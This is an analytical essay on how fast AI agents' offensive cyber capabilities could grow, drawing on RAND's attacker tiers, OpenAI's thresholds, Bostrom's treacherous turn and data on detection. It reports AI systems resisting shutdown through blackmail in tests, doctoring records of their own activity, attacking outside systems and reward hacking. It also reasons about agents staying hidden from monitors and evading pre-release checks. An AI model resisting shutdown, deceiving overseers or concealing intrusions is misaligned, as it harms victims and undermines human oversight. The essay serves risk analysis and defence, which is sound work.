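# How quickly the offensive cyber capability of AI systems can grow beyond unsophisticated attacks

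## What makes a cyberattack unsophisticated or sophisticated

A cyberattack is an attempt to enter, disrupt or steal from a computer system against its owner's wishes. For most of the history of computing, a person chose the target of each attack and decided what to do next, even when software did the repetitive work. AI agents can now make some of those decisions. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, like a command line or a web browser, so that it can take many steps by itself towards a goal such as breaking into a network.

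Researchers disagree about how quickly AI agents will become dangerous attackers. Some expect malicious agents to remain a nuisance for years, trying known attacks on poorly maintained machines, which would give the world time to learn from the damage. Others expect that stage to be short, with planned, deceptive operations following soon after. The disagreement is hard to settle partly because the word "sophisticated" is ambiguous, since an attack can be sophisticated in one respect and clumsy in another.

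### An intrusion from start to finish

A criminal group might want a ransom from a company that ships refrigerated food. The group first needs a foothold on one of the company's machines, and a common way to get one is through a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses the flaw. If staff connect from home through a program whose maker announced a flaw and published a fix on the same day in March, and the company has not installed it by June, the criminals have a known vulnerability to use. They may not have to write an exploit themselves, since other people's exploits for well-known flaws circulate. A zero-day is a much rarer kind of vulnerability, one that the software's maker does not know about when someone finds or uses it, so no fix exists. Finding one usually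 takes skill and time, and it loses much of its value once the maker learns of it.

Some ways to break into a system don't require faulty software. In social engineering, attackers get in by deceiving the people who use or maintain the system, for instance with a convincing phone call to the help desk. In a supply-chain attack, they compromise a product or component that a company already uses, such as its accounting software, and the company installs the hostile code itself with an ordinary update.

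The first machine the intruders break into rarely holds anything worth a ransom, so they explore the network, collect passwords, gain an administrator's rights and move from machine to machine until they reach the important servers, including those that hold the backups. This can take hours or months, and security software may raise an alarm at any point. In this case, they then copy the company's contracts, lock its files and leave a note demanding money. A group working for a government might instead have quietly read the company's mail for years.

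An attack chain is the whole sequence of steps from first access to the goal. Every step must succeed, so small failure rates compound. If a chain has ten steps and the attacker manages each one 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 35% of the time (0.9^10). At 99% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. Real attackers can often retry a failed step, so these figures somewhat understate their chances, but each retry also risks setting off an alarm.

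The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the field as asymmetric because an attacker needs only one exploitable vulnerability, while a defender has to secure every asset and entry point. This fits the first step of an attack well. In later steps the defender's odds improve somewhat, because the intruder has to succeed several times in a row and the defender may need to heed only one alarm.

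### Three dimensions of sophistication

When people call an attack sophisticated, most of them probably mean that it is technically difficult. In the simplest attacks, the attacker runs somebody else's exploit against a known vulnerability. The most difficult attacks require finding zero-days in hardened software, which is built and configured to withstand attack, and combining several of them because no single flaw gets through all the layers of defense.

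How much of the attack chain an attacker completes without help is a separate measure, and it is especially useful for judging AI agents. An agent may write an excellent exploit but still need a person to tell it where to use the exploit, what to do once inside, and how to recover when a password fails. That agent is a strong tool in a human attack, whereas one that gets from first access to the goal without anyone correcting it is itself an attacker, even if every step is ordinary.

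Strategy covers the choices around the technical work. A strategic attacker picks a victim for a reason, waits for a good moment, hides its traces, misleads the people who might stop it, and changes the plan when an approach stops working.

An attack can rate high on one measure of sophistication and low on the others. In one hypothetical case, a student spends weeks on a popular web-forum program and finds a zero-day in it, which takes skill. The same evening, he uses it on every forum he can reach and replaces each front page with a joke. Administrators notice within the hour, and the developer releases a fix by the weekend. His attack is technically difficult, but it rates close to zero on the other measures because it has only one step and he neither chose his targets nor hid anything.

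Two fraudsters who cannot program could telephone a building firm, pose as a new employee and obtain a working password. For four months they would only read mail, learning which supplier is about to send a large invoice and who approves payments. When that person goes on holiday, they would send their own invoice with a different account number. This attack uses no exploit, but it is patient, deceptive and aimed at a particular victim, and it would cost the firm a large sum.

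A crude attacker applies known techniques to whatever target is weak, with little planning or concealment. A capable strategist chooses targets, plans many steps ahead, adapts, deceives, and hides or waits when that serves its goal. The fraudsters are closer to the strategist, while the student is closer to the crude attacker despite his zero-day.

Capable attackers often use simple methods on purpose, which makes the evidence harder to interpret. Using a zero-day risks exposing it, so there is no reason to use one if the target has left an old flaw open. A record of attacks through familiar weaknesses therefore shows what it takes to get into typical organisations, but it is much weaker evidence of the most the attackers could have done.

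### RAND's five tiers of attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) ranks attackers by the resources behind them. The report, published by the American research organisation RAND, examines how AI companies can stop thieves from copying their models' parameters. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including national-security officials and security staff at AI companies. It defines five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, each describing the people, time and money behind one particular operation.

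| Tier | Kind of operation | People | Time | Budget | Already in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempt | One person, broadly capable in security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2 | Professional, opportunistic | One person, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider also has access |
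| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading cyber-capable institution | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

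The budget grows a millionfold from the bottom tier to the top, with the largest jumps from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. RAND presents the tiers as thresholds along a continuum, so an attacker can fall between two tiers. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up about protecting know-how instead of parameters, matches its own security levels to the same five tiers.

The scale uses resources as a proxy for ability. This works for human teams, because the cost of employing ten experienced professionals for several months is fairly predictable. AI weakens the link between resources and ability. If an agent could do in a weekend what those ten people do in several months, one person with $1,000 could mount something close to an OC3 operation. The definitions allow for this, because they rate an operation by the human team whose capability it matches, and an agent's operation can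 be rated the same way. But some entries in the table would be hard for any model to supply, such as legal cover, officers on the ground and access that a state has cultivated for decades, so even a very able agent could fall short of OC4 or OC5 in practice.

The tiers also combine technical difficulty, chain length and strategy. With more people and time, attackers can carry out attacks that are more difficult, longer and more strategic, but you can't infer from the tier alone which of these a given attacker can manage.

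### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ranks models instead of attackers. It sets levels of ability at which the company must add protections. In general, "High" means that a model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" means that it poses a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat. The framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

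OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The model can do this by automating operations from end to end against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. The harm OpenAI associates with this level is mostly a larger number of the attacks that already happen. OpenAI later described High as the ability to develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or to give real help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies and industrial sites.

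OpenAI classes a model as Critical if it can, without human intervention, find zero-days of every severity and build working exploits for them in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A model is also Critical if, told only what an attack should achieve, it can work out "novel strategies" for attacking hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish. OpenAI regards novel operations as the most serious threat because they are unpredictable and scarce.

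This wording dates from April 2025 and may not last. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the framework would change, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, repeats both Critical conditions unchanged. The November system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) still sorts models into High and Critical.

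The fact that either condition is enough matters a great deal for pace. The zero-day condition covers technical difficulty and enough independence to do the research alone. Only the other condition mentions strategy. A model could therefore qualify as Critical through its exploits before anyone had shown that it could choose a victim, stay hidden for a month or deceive a help desk. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to which OpenAI gave the label, after it built working exploits from new flaws in a hardened browser and operating system. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explained the label in plain language by restating the zero-day condition, without mentioning strategy.

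Another entry in the framework, "Long-range Autonomy", comes closer to the capable strategist. It is a model's ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, enough for something like a High-level cyberattack, without human direction and with successful social engineering where needed. OpenAI lists this as a research category, which means the company studies it but has set no High or Critical threshold for it.

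So neither scale measures sophistication as a whole. The National Academies also found no widely accepted framework for evaluating AI-enabled cyber capabilities or tracking how they change.

### Capability, availability and use

Neither scale measures how much of a model's ability reaches the people who would misuse it. Capability is what a model can do in a test, usually with good tools, a large budget and its safeguards switched off. (Safeguards are the trained refusals, filters and account checks meant to stop a deployed model from helping with attacks.) Availability is what attackers can get access to, and use is what they do with it.

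GPT-6 Astra shows how a model's capabilities can differ from what most users can access. OpenAI planned a general release but reserved the most advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers, with a programme for defenders to follow. Safeguards restrict what everyone else can get, but they don't stop every request. On OpenAI's own set of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That test covers only the model's own refusals. OpenAI adds filters and account monitoring, but a determined person can try more than once.

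An attacker can avoid the safeguards altogether by running a model privately. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and a thief who copied a closed model's parameters could do much the same. RAND chose to study parameters because whoever holds them can run the model without restrictions or monitoring, and needs little more than computing power and knowledge of the model's design.

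Availability matters less when no human attacker is involved. OpenAI plans both for malicious people using the model and for the model taking harmful actions that nobody authorised. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that a model has attacked outside systems during its own developer's tests. A model that does this uses whatever abilities it has at the time, so public release dates and access rules are no guide to the risk.

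Attackers can take a long time to adopt a capability after it becomes available. A criminal who earns enough by attacking unpatched servers has little reason to try anything more sophisticated, and a cautious one may not trust a new tool with an operation that took months to prepare. Records also overrepresent crude attacks, because investigators can count only the attacks they detect, and crude attackers are easier to detect.

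OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders can use advanced AI to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same means. That window is the delay between a capability's first appearance in a laboratory and its wide availability. The interval between crude and strategic attacks is a separate measure, and its length can differ for capability, availability and use. For capability, it runs from the first model that can complete a crude attack unaided to the first that can plan and complete a strategic one in a test. For availability, it runs from the day ordinary criminals can obtain an agent capable of crude attacks to the day they can obtain one capable of strategic attacks. For use, it runs from the first crude attacks by AI agents on real victims to the first strategic ones. The date of those first strategic attacks will be the hardest to establish,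 because an agent that conceals itself well may have been at work for months before anyone finds it.

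## Whether the first malicious AI agents would be crude or strategic

Some malicious AI agents act for a person, such as a criminal or an intelligence officer, who supplies both the goal and the malice. Others might attack computers in pursuit of their own goals, which their developers never intended. People who expect crude attackers first often have a different kind of agent in mind from people who expect strategic ones early, and an argument that works for one kind can fail for the other.

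### The case for crude attackers first

For agents that people direct, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Running a known attack against a poorly maintained machine takes less ability than planning an operation and concealing it, so models can do the former first.
2. At any given time, weaker models are more numerous and less guarded than the strongest ones. Users of open-weight models can also remove whatever safeguards came with them.
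3. Among the many people who have a weak model, some will attack with it as soon as it can break into anything.
4. So crude attacks by AI agents come first, and they outnumber strategic ones.

The premises are plausible for amateurs and petty criminals, but they don't show how long the crude period would last. If freely available models take only months to catch up with the most capable ones, the period could end before a typical company has finished buying better protection. The argument is also weak for states, because an intelligence service can get a strong model, has experienced staff to direct it, and doesn't need to attack as soon as it can.

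The argument that the first AI agents with goals of their own would be crude comes from a debate about AI far more capable than humans. In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) used the name "sordid stumble" for the view that an AI without the values people want it to have will reveal this before it can deceive them, and that its developers will then correct it or shut it down. They attributed the view to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who had not named it.

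Goertzel's own claim was somewhat different. In a 2015 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he imagined people teaching a system human values, consistently and in real situations, while its intelligence rises to the human level. The system has little computing power beyond what it needs to do as its teachers ask. He argued that it would very likely come to hold those values sincerely, because human values are so complex that faking them would be harder than having them, and "maintaining a web of lies rapidly gets very complicated". His thesis was mainly that good teaching works. Baum and colleagues inferred the stumble from his reasoning, concluding that an AI whose teaching has failed would probably misbehave in plain view before it learned that people object and how to fake the behaviour they want.

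This reasoning applies only partly to cyberattacks. An AI that pretends for years to share someone's values has to keep many lies consistent across every conversation, while an intruder may need only one false identity for a handful of emails. Goertzel's condition about computing power also matters, because an operator can give an agent a lot of it for a single job. He conceded that his thesis might hold better for some designs of mind than for others. Language models learn by imitating text from many writers, so adopting a false voice may be unusually easy for them.

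Baum and colleagues add that an AI with little skill at deception can still succeed if nobody is looking closely. Many organisations barely monitor their networks, so even a crude agent may go undetected for a while.

### Bostrom's treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for strategic behaviour in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In the extract published as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he describes an AI that cooperates while it is weak, and does so more and more as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning. He calls this the treacherous turn. In its simplest form, the argument is:

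1. An AI has goals that differ from what its developers want, and it understands that they would change it or shut it down if they noticed.
2. It can plan ahead, so it can work out that good behaviour now serves those goals better than resistance.
3. At some level of ability, acting on the goals starts to pay more than cooperating.
4. So the first visible sign of the bad goals is a competent attack.

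The Alignment Forum's entry *Treacherous Turn* breaks the third premise into thresholds, including the ability to take things by force and the ability to resist being shut down. An AI below these thresholds does better by trading with people and seeming friendly.

Bostrom was especially worried about what people would learn in the meantime. In his scenario, driverless trucks crash and military drones fire on civilians, but accidents become rarer as the systems improve, so the public concludes that smarter AI is safer. That is true for years and then stops being true. He even allows for an AI that deliberately malfunctions in some reassuring way so that the engineers who examine it place more trust in its successor. This version is hard to test because both good behaviour and visible failure can be part of the AI's plan.

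Bostrom and Goertzel both allow for a stage in which an AI has bad goals and hides them poorly. They disagree about whether people will catch the AI at that stage, which depends largely on how long the stage lasts. People may not run the right test if a model passes through it during a few days of training, but millions of users will encounter the problem if models at that stage are on sale for a year.

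A cyberattack can also succeed at a much lower level of capability than Bostrom's scenario requires, in which an AI waits until nobody can stop it. An agent that needs computing power or money from one company only has to go unnoticed at that company, so careful behaviour could help it long before any AI could overpower its developers. But smaller gains also give an agent less reason to wait, and an agent that attacks often will sometimes get caught.

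The other reason to expect early strategy is that AI agents may acquire their skills in a different order from many human hackers, who begin with other people's tools and learn planning and concealment over a career. A language model learns to plan and persuade from general text and from training on many kinds of long tasks, so it may already have these abilities when its hacking becomes good enough to matter. Some evidence for this comes from a controlled 2025 test recounted in *The Perilous State of Frontier AI*. Leading models that were handling a company's email on their own tried to prevent their shutdown by blackmailing a fictional executive. Anthropic later reduced the blackmail rate to zero in 50,000 simulations but warned that the fix might not carry over to other situations, and a 2026 follow-up confirmed this concern. SoftwareSeni's *AI Model Risk and Rogue Agents* reports that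 in July 2026 agents invented identities and doctored records of their own activity without being told to deceive.

These cases are good evidence that deception doesn't require training in crime, but weaker evidence that AI systems have the patience a treacherous turn needs. Blackmailing an executive whose secrets are in the inbox requires only one clever and rather reckless move, while an AI that stays hidden in a network for three months has to show restraint at every step.

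### What a human operator can supply

An attack doesn't need a strategic model if a strategic person is running it. The operator can pick the victim, decide when to strike, and arrange to launder the money, while the agent does the technical work. State operators who used Claude in 2025 worked this way. So even if models can break in before they can plan, which is the first premise of the case for crude attackers, a skilled team can still use them to carry out a strategic attack.

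The need for human judgement limits who can use AI agents for well-planned attacks. Unskilled criminals lack that judgement, and skilled groups have limited time to supervise the agents. But if one experienced operator can oversee ten intrusions instead of carrying out one, the number of well-planned attacks might rise tenfold without any new group acquiring the ability. To the victims, this could look like a sudden jump in AI sophistication, even though most of the sophistication would come from the operator.

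AI models can also supply strategy to the people using them. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, a newsletter from August 2026, describes an intrusion investigated by Dragos, a company that specialises in the security of industrial systems. The attackers were using Claude and had "no prior objective" to go after the machinery that the victim's computers controlled. The model identified the relevant systems by itself, rated them a "crown jewel asset" and worked out a possible way to reach them. The attack on the machinery failed, but the model had given its operators an idea of what was worth attacking. People had already decided to enter the network, so the model did not plan a whole campaign. The case is still evidence against the view that humans supply all the strategy and agents only carry it out.

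### Why attackers use the least skill that works

A run of crude attacks might mean that the attackers can't do better, or that better attacks weren't worth the extra cost. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by the security researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, tries to explain why most internet users seem to get through each year unharmed even though so many of them have exploitable weaknesses. It argues that anyone who attacks people in bulk has to make a profit on average. Guessing a password from the name of a customer's dog may open the occasional bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than those accounts are worth.

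Herley developed the point in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*. For an attacker who wants money, the average gain over all attempts, including failures, must exceed the average cost, which includes finding suitable victims and turning access into cash. Suitable victims are hard to find. Suppose that one person in 10,000 is worth a tailored attack, and that the attacker breaks even if one attempt in 20 pays off. He then needs a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among worthwhile victims as among everyone else. By Herley's figures, even a positive mammogram, a test that medicine has spent decades improving, is only about 14.5 times as common among women with cancer as among women without it.

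Data on real attacks are consistent with this. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (Allodi and Etalle, 2018) reviewed studies of attacks from the years before language models. One historical record of attacks worldwide contained fewer than 20 zero-days, two of which together accounted for about two million attacks. The ready-made attack kits sold in criminal markets typically held three or four exploits each. Attackers used the same exploits for around 600 days before replacing them at scale. More recent figures look similar. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025) cites monitoring data in which attackers exploit about 2.5–3% of published vulnerabilities in any 30-day period.

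Allodi and Etalle also modelled the decision whether to stop after the first break-in or go deeper into the network. Let *V* be everything the attacker could gain and α the share available immediately, for example by spreading ransomware. Going deeper succeeds with probability *p*, costs *C* and takes time *t*. The prize loses value as time passes, at a rate δ that measures the attacker's impatience. Going deeper is worthwhile only if

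*p*(1 − α)*V* · e^(−δ*t*) > *C*

The simulation used *V* = 1,000, *p* = 0.8, δ = 0.8 and *C* = 200. If α is 0.2, a second stage that takes one unit of time brings in about 288 for a cost of 200. One that takes two units brings in only 129, so a sensible criminal would take the quick ransom and leave. If an AI agent does the exploring and the cost falls to 20, the two-unit stage becomes clearly profitable, and even a four-unit stage, which brings in 26, is barely profitable. A state with a δ close to zero would have continued to the second stage even at a cost of 200.

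People often use the least-effort argument to explain why attacks stay crude, but it also gives a reason why they might stop being crude rather abruptly. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) makes this case about criminals. Attackers have so far had to choose between putting a lot of work into one valuable victim and using the same generic attack on everyone. A cheap model that can read whatever it finds on each machine could let them tailor attacks to many victims at once. When they wrote, Carlini and colleagues still rated models below expert humans at finding and exploiting flaws, but they thought tailoring would pay anyway, because a model that fails on 10% of its victims loses only 10% of the profit.

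That last step holds for many short attacks on separate victims, but not for one long intrusion, where errors compound and any of them can set off an alarm. Falling costs should therefore lead to large-scale tailored blackmail and fraud sooner than to long, hidden campaigns.

The least-effort argument shows only that attackers who use crude methods may be capable of more. One way to test this is to watch what happens after organisations fix the common flaws. If attackers switch to harder methods within weeks, they already had the skill, but if attacks simply decline, they probably didn't. The argument also depends on the attacker wanting money. It is weaker for spies, and it is hard to say what "not worth the effort" would mean to an agent with its own goals whose only expense is computing time, particularly if someone else pays for it.

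### What the public record leaves out

Concealment distorts the record further through a selection effect, because whatever makes an attack sophisticated also makes it less likely to be discovered. Suppose that AI agents carry out 100 intrusions in a year, 80 of them crude and 20 careful, and that investigators discover 90% of the crude ones and 10% of the careful ones. The public record will contain 72 crude intrusions and two careful ones. Careful intrusions would therefore be a fifth of all the attacks but less than 3% of the cases that anyone can study.

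Some of the distortion arises even without concealment. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* points out that attacks needing separate effort for each victim reach only a tiny fraction of users, so most people cannot learn about them from their own experience. The record also depends on what companies disclose. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published a list in 2026 called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. That difference probably reflects how much each company publishes at least as much as how its models behave. METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies kept to themselves or never caught.

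If nobody has found a careful agent, that is decent evidence against a large wave of moderately careful ones but almost no evidence against a few very careful ones. If investigators had a 10% chance of discovering each careful intrusion, all 20 in the example would go unnoticed about 12% of the time, and five would all go unnoticed 59% of the time. If the chance were 1% for each, all 20 would go unnoticed 82% of the time.

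The selection effect could explain why careful agents are missing from the record, but it is not evidence that they exist. It is easy to misuse because it can explain away any lack of evidence. To tell whether careful agents are going undetected or don't exist, researchers need observations that would differ between the two cases.

The most direct way to find out whether careful agents are escaping detection would be to search a random sample of networks thoroughly, whether or not any alarm had gone off. If careful agents are common, the search will turn up intrusions that routine monitoring missed. Stolen data or money with no known break-in behind it would also suggest careful agents, as would old intrusions that come to light later. Because of such late discoveries, the record for any given year stays incomplete for some time afterwards. Attackers differ in how careful they are, so if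 very careful agents are at work, investigators should also be catching some moderately careful ones. A record with plenty of crude agents and none more careful suggests that very careful agents are absent.

An investigator who finds a competent intrusion may attribute it to a competent human rather than an AI agent. AI companies can help, because the logs of a hosted model show the agent's actions even when the victim notices nothing, but they have no such logs for a model that an attacker runs privately. Trends are also hard to interpret. A rise in sophisticated cases could come from changes in what attackers do or from changes in detection and reporting, and *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* cautions that researchers need to separate the two.

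None of this would find an AI that is waiting to attack, since it hasn't broken into anything yet. Only tests of the model itself could find it, and they can miss things too. *The Perilous State of Frontier AI* describes a pre-release check that cannot detect behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Behaviour that occurs once in a million messages would pass the check and then occur a thousand times in every billion. An AI that behaved well because it suspected it was being tested would be even harder to catch.

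### Whether early failures would serve as warnings

People who expect the first malicious agents to be crude often find this reassuring, because a clumsy attack that fails in public would alert everyone else. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* defines a warning shot as a public display of misalignment, meaning an AI acting on goals its developers didn't intend, that falls short of threatening human survival. Early writing on AI safety often assumed there would be no warning shots. The essay considers that less likely now, partly because AI abilities have turned out so uneven. A model that is excellent at one thing and foolish at another seems likely to overreach where people can see it. A careless agent's failure may also make it harder for more careful agents to succeed, since it prompts people to fix flaws and inspect their own systems more closely.

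But a visible failure is useful only if people act on it in time. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* examines several possible warning shots, including cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and concludes that quite possibly none will bring an adequate response. People may also learn the wrong lesson. A company hit by a crude attack through an old flaw will fix old flaws, which is worth doing but won't stop an agent that tricks the help desk over the phone.

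The incidents of July 2026 changed some minds. A columnist for The Star had earlier set aside AI's threat to human survival as a premature subject, but took it up in *When AI goes rogue* (2026) because of the incidents. Those incidents had warning signs of their own. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* quotes an August letter to OpenAI from state attorneys general, which cited reports of several "red flags" inside the company before the July intrusion, including an agent that had left instructions for future versions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) presents a framework for tracking such signs and getting them to policymakers. When signs first appear inside a company, the framework depends on the company noticing them and telling someone.

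## Why offensive capability could grow fast, and what could slow it

An early failure by crude attackers is a useful warning only if more capable ones take a while to follow. There are six main reasons to think they could follow quickly. Most of these concern the technical side of an attack and the number of steps an agent can complete unaided, whereas the reasons to expect delay mostly concern strategy. Both sets of reasons could be right, in which case the next few generations of agents would be much better at breaking in than at staying hidden, where they would be mediocre.

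### Small gains in reliability

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes one on which a complete attack takes 32 steps. As with the ten-step chain earlier, if an agent gets one try at each step and succeeds at each independently with probability *p*, it completes the attack with probability *p*^32.

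| Success at each step | Success over all 32 steps | Average steps completed before a failure | Longest chain with at least even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.4% | 8.7 | 6 steps |
| 95% | 19.4% | 15.3 | 13 steps |
| 98% | 52.4% | 23.3 | 34 steps |
| 99% | 72.5% | 27.2 | 68 steps |

Raising an agent's success rate per step from 90% to 95% would look minor on a test of single steps, but it makes a complete attack more than five times as likely. Suppose an evaluator gives each agent ten attempts and counts only complete attacks. The 90% agent has a 71% chance of completing none, while the 95% agent has an 88% chance of completing at least one. The second agent would appear to have a new ability, although it has the same skills as the first and is only more reliable. The average number of completed steps rises more gradually, so evaluators who track it should be surprised less often.

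*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) rearranges the formula to show that the longest chain an agent completes with probability *s* has about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. When *p* is already high, halving the failure rate per step roughly doubles that length, which is why the last column goes from 34 to 68 between 98% and 99%. If developers halve the failure rate at regular intervals, the length of attack that agents can complete grows exponentially, even though each halving adds less to single-step accuracy than the one before.

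Retries have an even larger effect. If the agent has an 80% chance of success at each step and gets only one try, it completes all 32 steps about once in 1,300 attempts. With three independent tries per step, it gets through each step 99.2% of the time (1 − 0.2³) and completes the whole attack about 77% of the time. So an agent that learns to notice its own failures and try again could go from almost always failing to usually succeeding, without getting better at any single action.

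### Where the chain formula goes wrong

Real steps affect one another, and the formula errs in both directions. It underestimates success when some targets are much easier than others. If an agent succeeds at 99% of steps on half of all networks and 81% on the other half, its average is 90%, as in the top row of the table. But it would take over about 36% of the networks, almost all of them easy ones, instead of the 3.4% the formula gives.

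Differences between targets can also mislead people who study the data. Ord (2025) found in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that METR's results roughly fit a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need for the task. He changed his mind in February 2026, and *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* concludes that an agent's risk of failure falls as it gets further into a task. Long attacks would then be easier than a constant chance of failure implies.

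But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot establish this. In the example with two kinds of network, the failure rate falls from 10% at the first step to 1.4% at the twentieth even though the agent never becomes more reliable, because nearly all the attempts that survive that long are on easy networks.

Zhao also tested two open reasoning models on pairs of tasks that began with the same steps, with one task twice as long as the other. In all four experiments, the models did worse on the shared steps in the longer task, largely because its prompt contained longer lists. If hacking agents behave similarly, they will be less reliable in a long attack than their results on short exercises suggest.

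A model's errors can also lead it to make more errors. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum of numbers from a list, and planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more wrong answers a model's history contained, the more mistakes it made later, and larger models were just as vulnerable. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, so it may matter less for current agents. Models still do worse on longer tasks, however. On the 3D-simulation tasks in *ExeWorldBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short tasks. Its score declined much less when it ran inside OpenAI's Codex tool, which suggests that the software around a model accounts for part of its reliability.

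The least realistic assumption is probably that retries are independent. An agent that fails because it lacks some piece of knowledge will fail again. If every failure in the 80% example were like that, three tries would succeed no more often than one. And if each failed try has a one-in-ten chance of setting off an alarm that ends the attack, the 77% chance of success drops to 38%.

### Success that a program can check

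In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the behaviour that scores well more likely. This works best when attempts are easy to score and the scores are hard to dispute. Hacking exercises suit it well, because a program can check whether the agent has obtained a piece of hidden text. Some kinds of software flaw are almost as easy to verify. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs found by an earlier model, and that all of them were real.

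Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, describes training of this kind in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). The tasks cover coding, general work, images and cybersecurity, and the model makes about 25,000 attempts for each update. Scores on Xiaomi's cybersecurity test rose steadily. This stage of training cost $2.6 million for the larger of two models. The security company Bugcrowd also builds cybersecurity exercises of this kind and sells them to developers of leading models.

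Training can reach a threshold, as testing can. Xiaomi runs 16 attempts at each task and discards the results if all succeed or all fail, because the model can't learn from comparing them. If a model completed each step of a 32-step attack with 80% reliability, only about 1 in 80 groups of 16 attempts would contain a success. At 90% reliability, 43% of groups would. Complete attacks could therefore become useful for training rather suddenly, unless designers were already giving credit for partial progress.

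Automatic scoring teaches models to do whatever earns the score, even when that isn't the intended skill. Xiaomi needed several layers of protection against models that collect the reward without doing the task properly. If the score depends only on finding the hidden text, an easily detected intrusion earns as much as a stealthy one. Rapid progress from this kind of training should therefore be uneven, with large gains on exercises that have a clear answer and smaller gains in concealment.

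### Programming skill that carries over

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a limited group of companies and open-source developers access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview. According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to hack. They attribute its hacking skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The improvement over Anthropic's earlier model, Opus 4.6, was abrupt. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

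Writing an exploit involves several steps that must all succeed, so small gains in reliability at each step could explain part of that jump. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's researchers were most worried by the model's ability to both build the components of an attack and combine them into a complete chain.

If hacking skill comes largely from programming skill, commercial demand for better coding models also drives gains in hacking. Developers would also struggle to remove hacking skill without harming programming skill, since the improvements that help a model exploit flaws also help it patch them. Hacking and coding scores should then rise together, and so far they roughly have. AISI's estimates of the doubling time for hacking tasks are close to METR's for software tasks.

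The skill doesn't carry over evenly, however. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on tests that mostly measure exploit development, but finds its advance in discovering flaws much harder to judge. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already examined, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Much of strategy also has little to do with programming. Getting better at writing code may not help a model judge when to stop reading a victim's email and send the false invoice.

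### More computing effort per attempt

An agent's token budget is the amount of text it may read and write on one attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for ten models on 71 hacking puzzles, with budgets of up to 50 million tokens. All ten were still improving as the budget reached that limit. Newer models solved harder puzzles and solved them more reliably.

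AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimates their hacking ability. Without that limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate the length of task at which they start to fail. Published scores can therefore understate what a well-funded attacker could do, and the same model can become more dangerous after its release as users spend more on it or prices fall.

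Attackers can also improve an agent with little computing power. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that an adversary with eight GPU-hours could improve an agent's performance on a set of hacking puzzles by more than 40% relative to the baseline.

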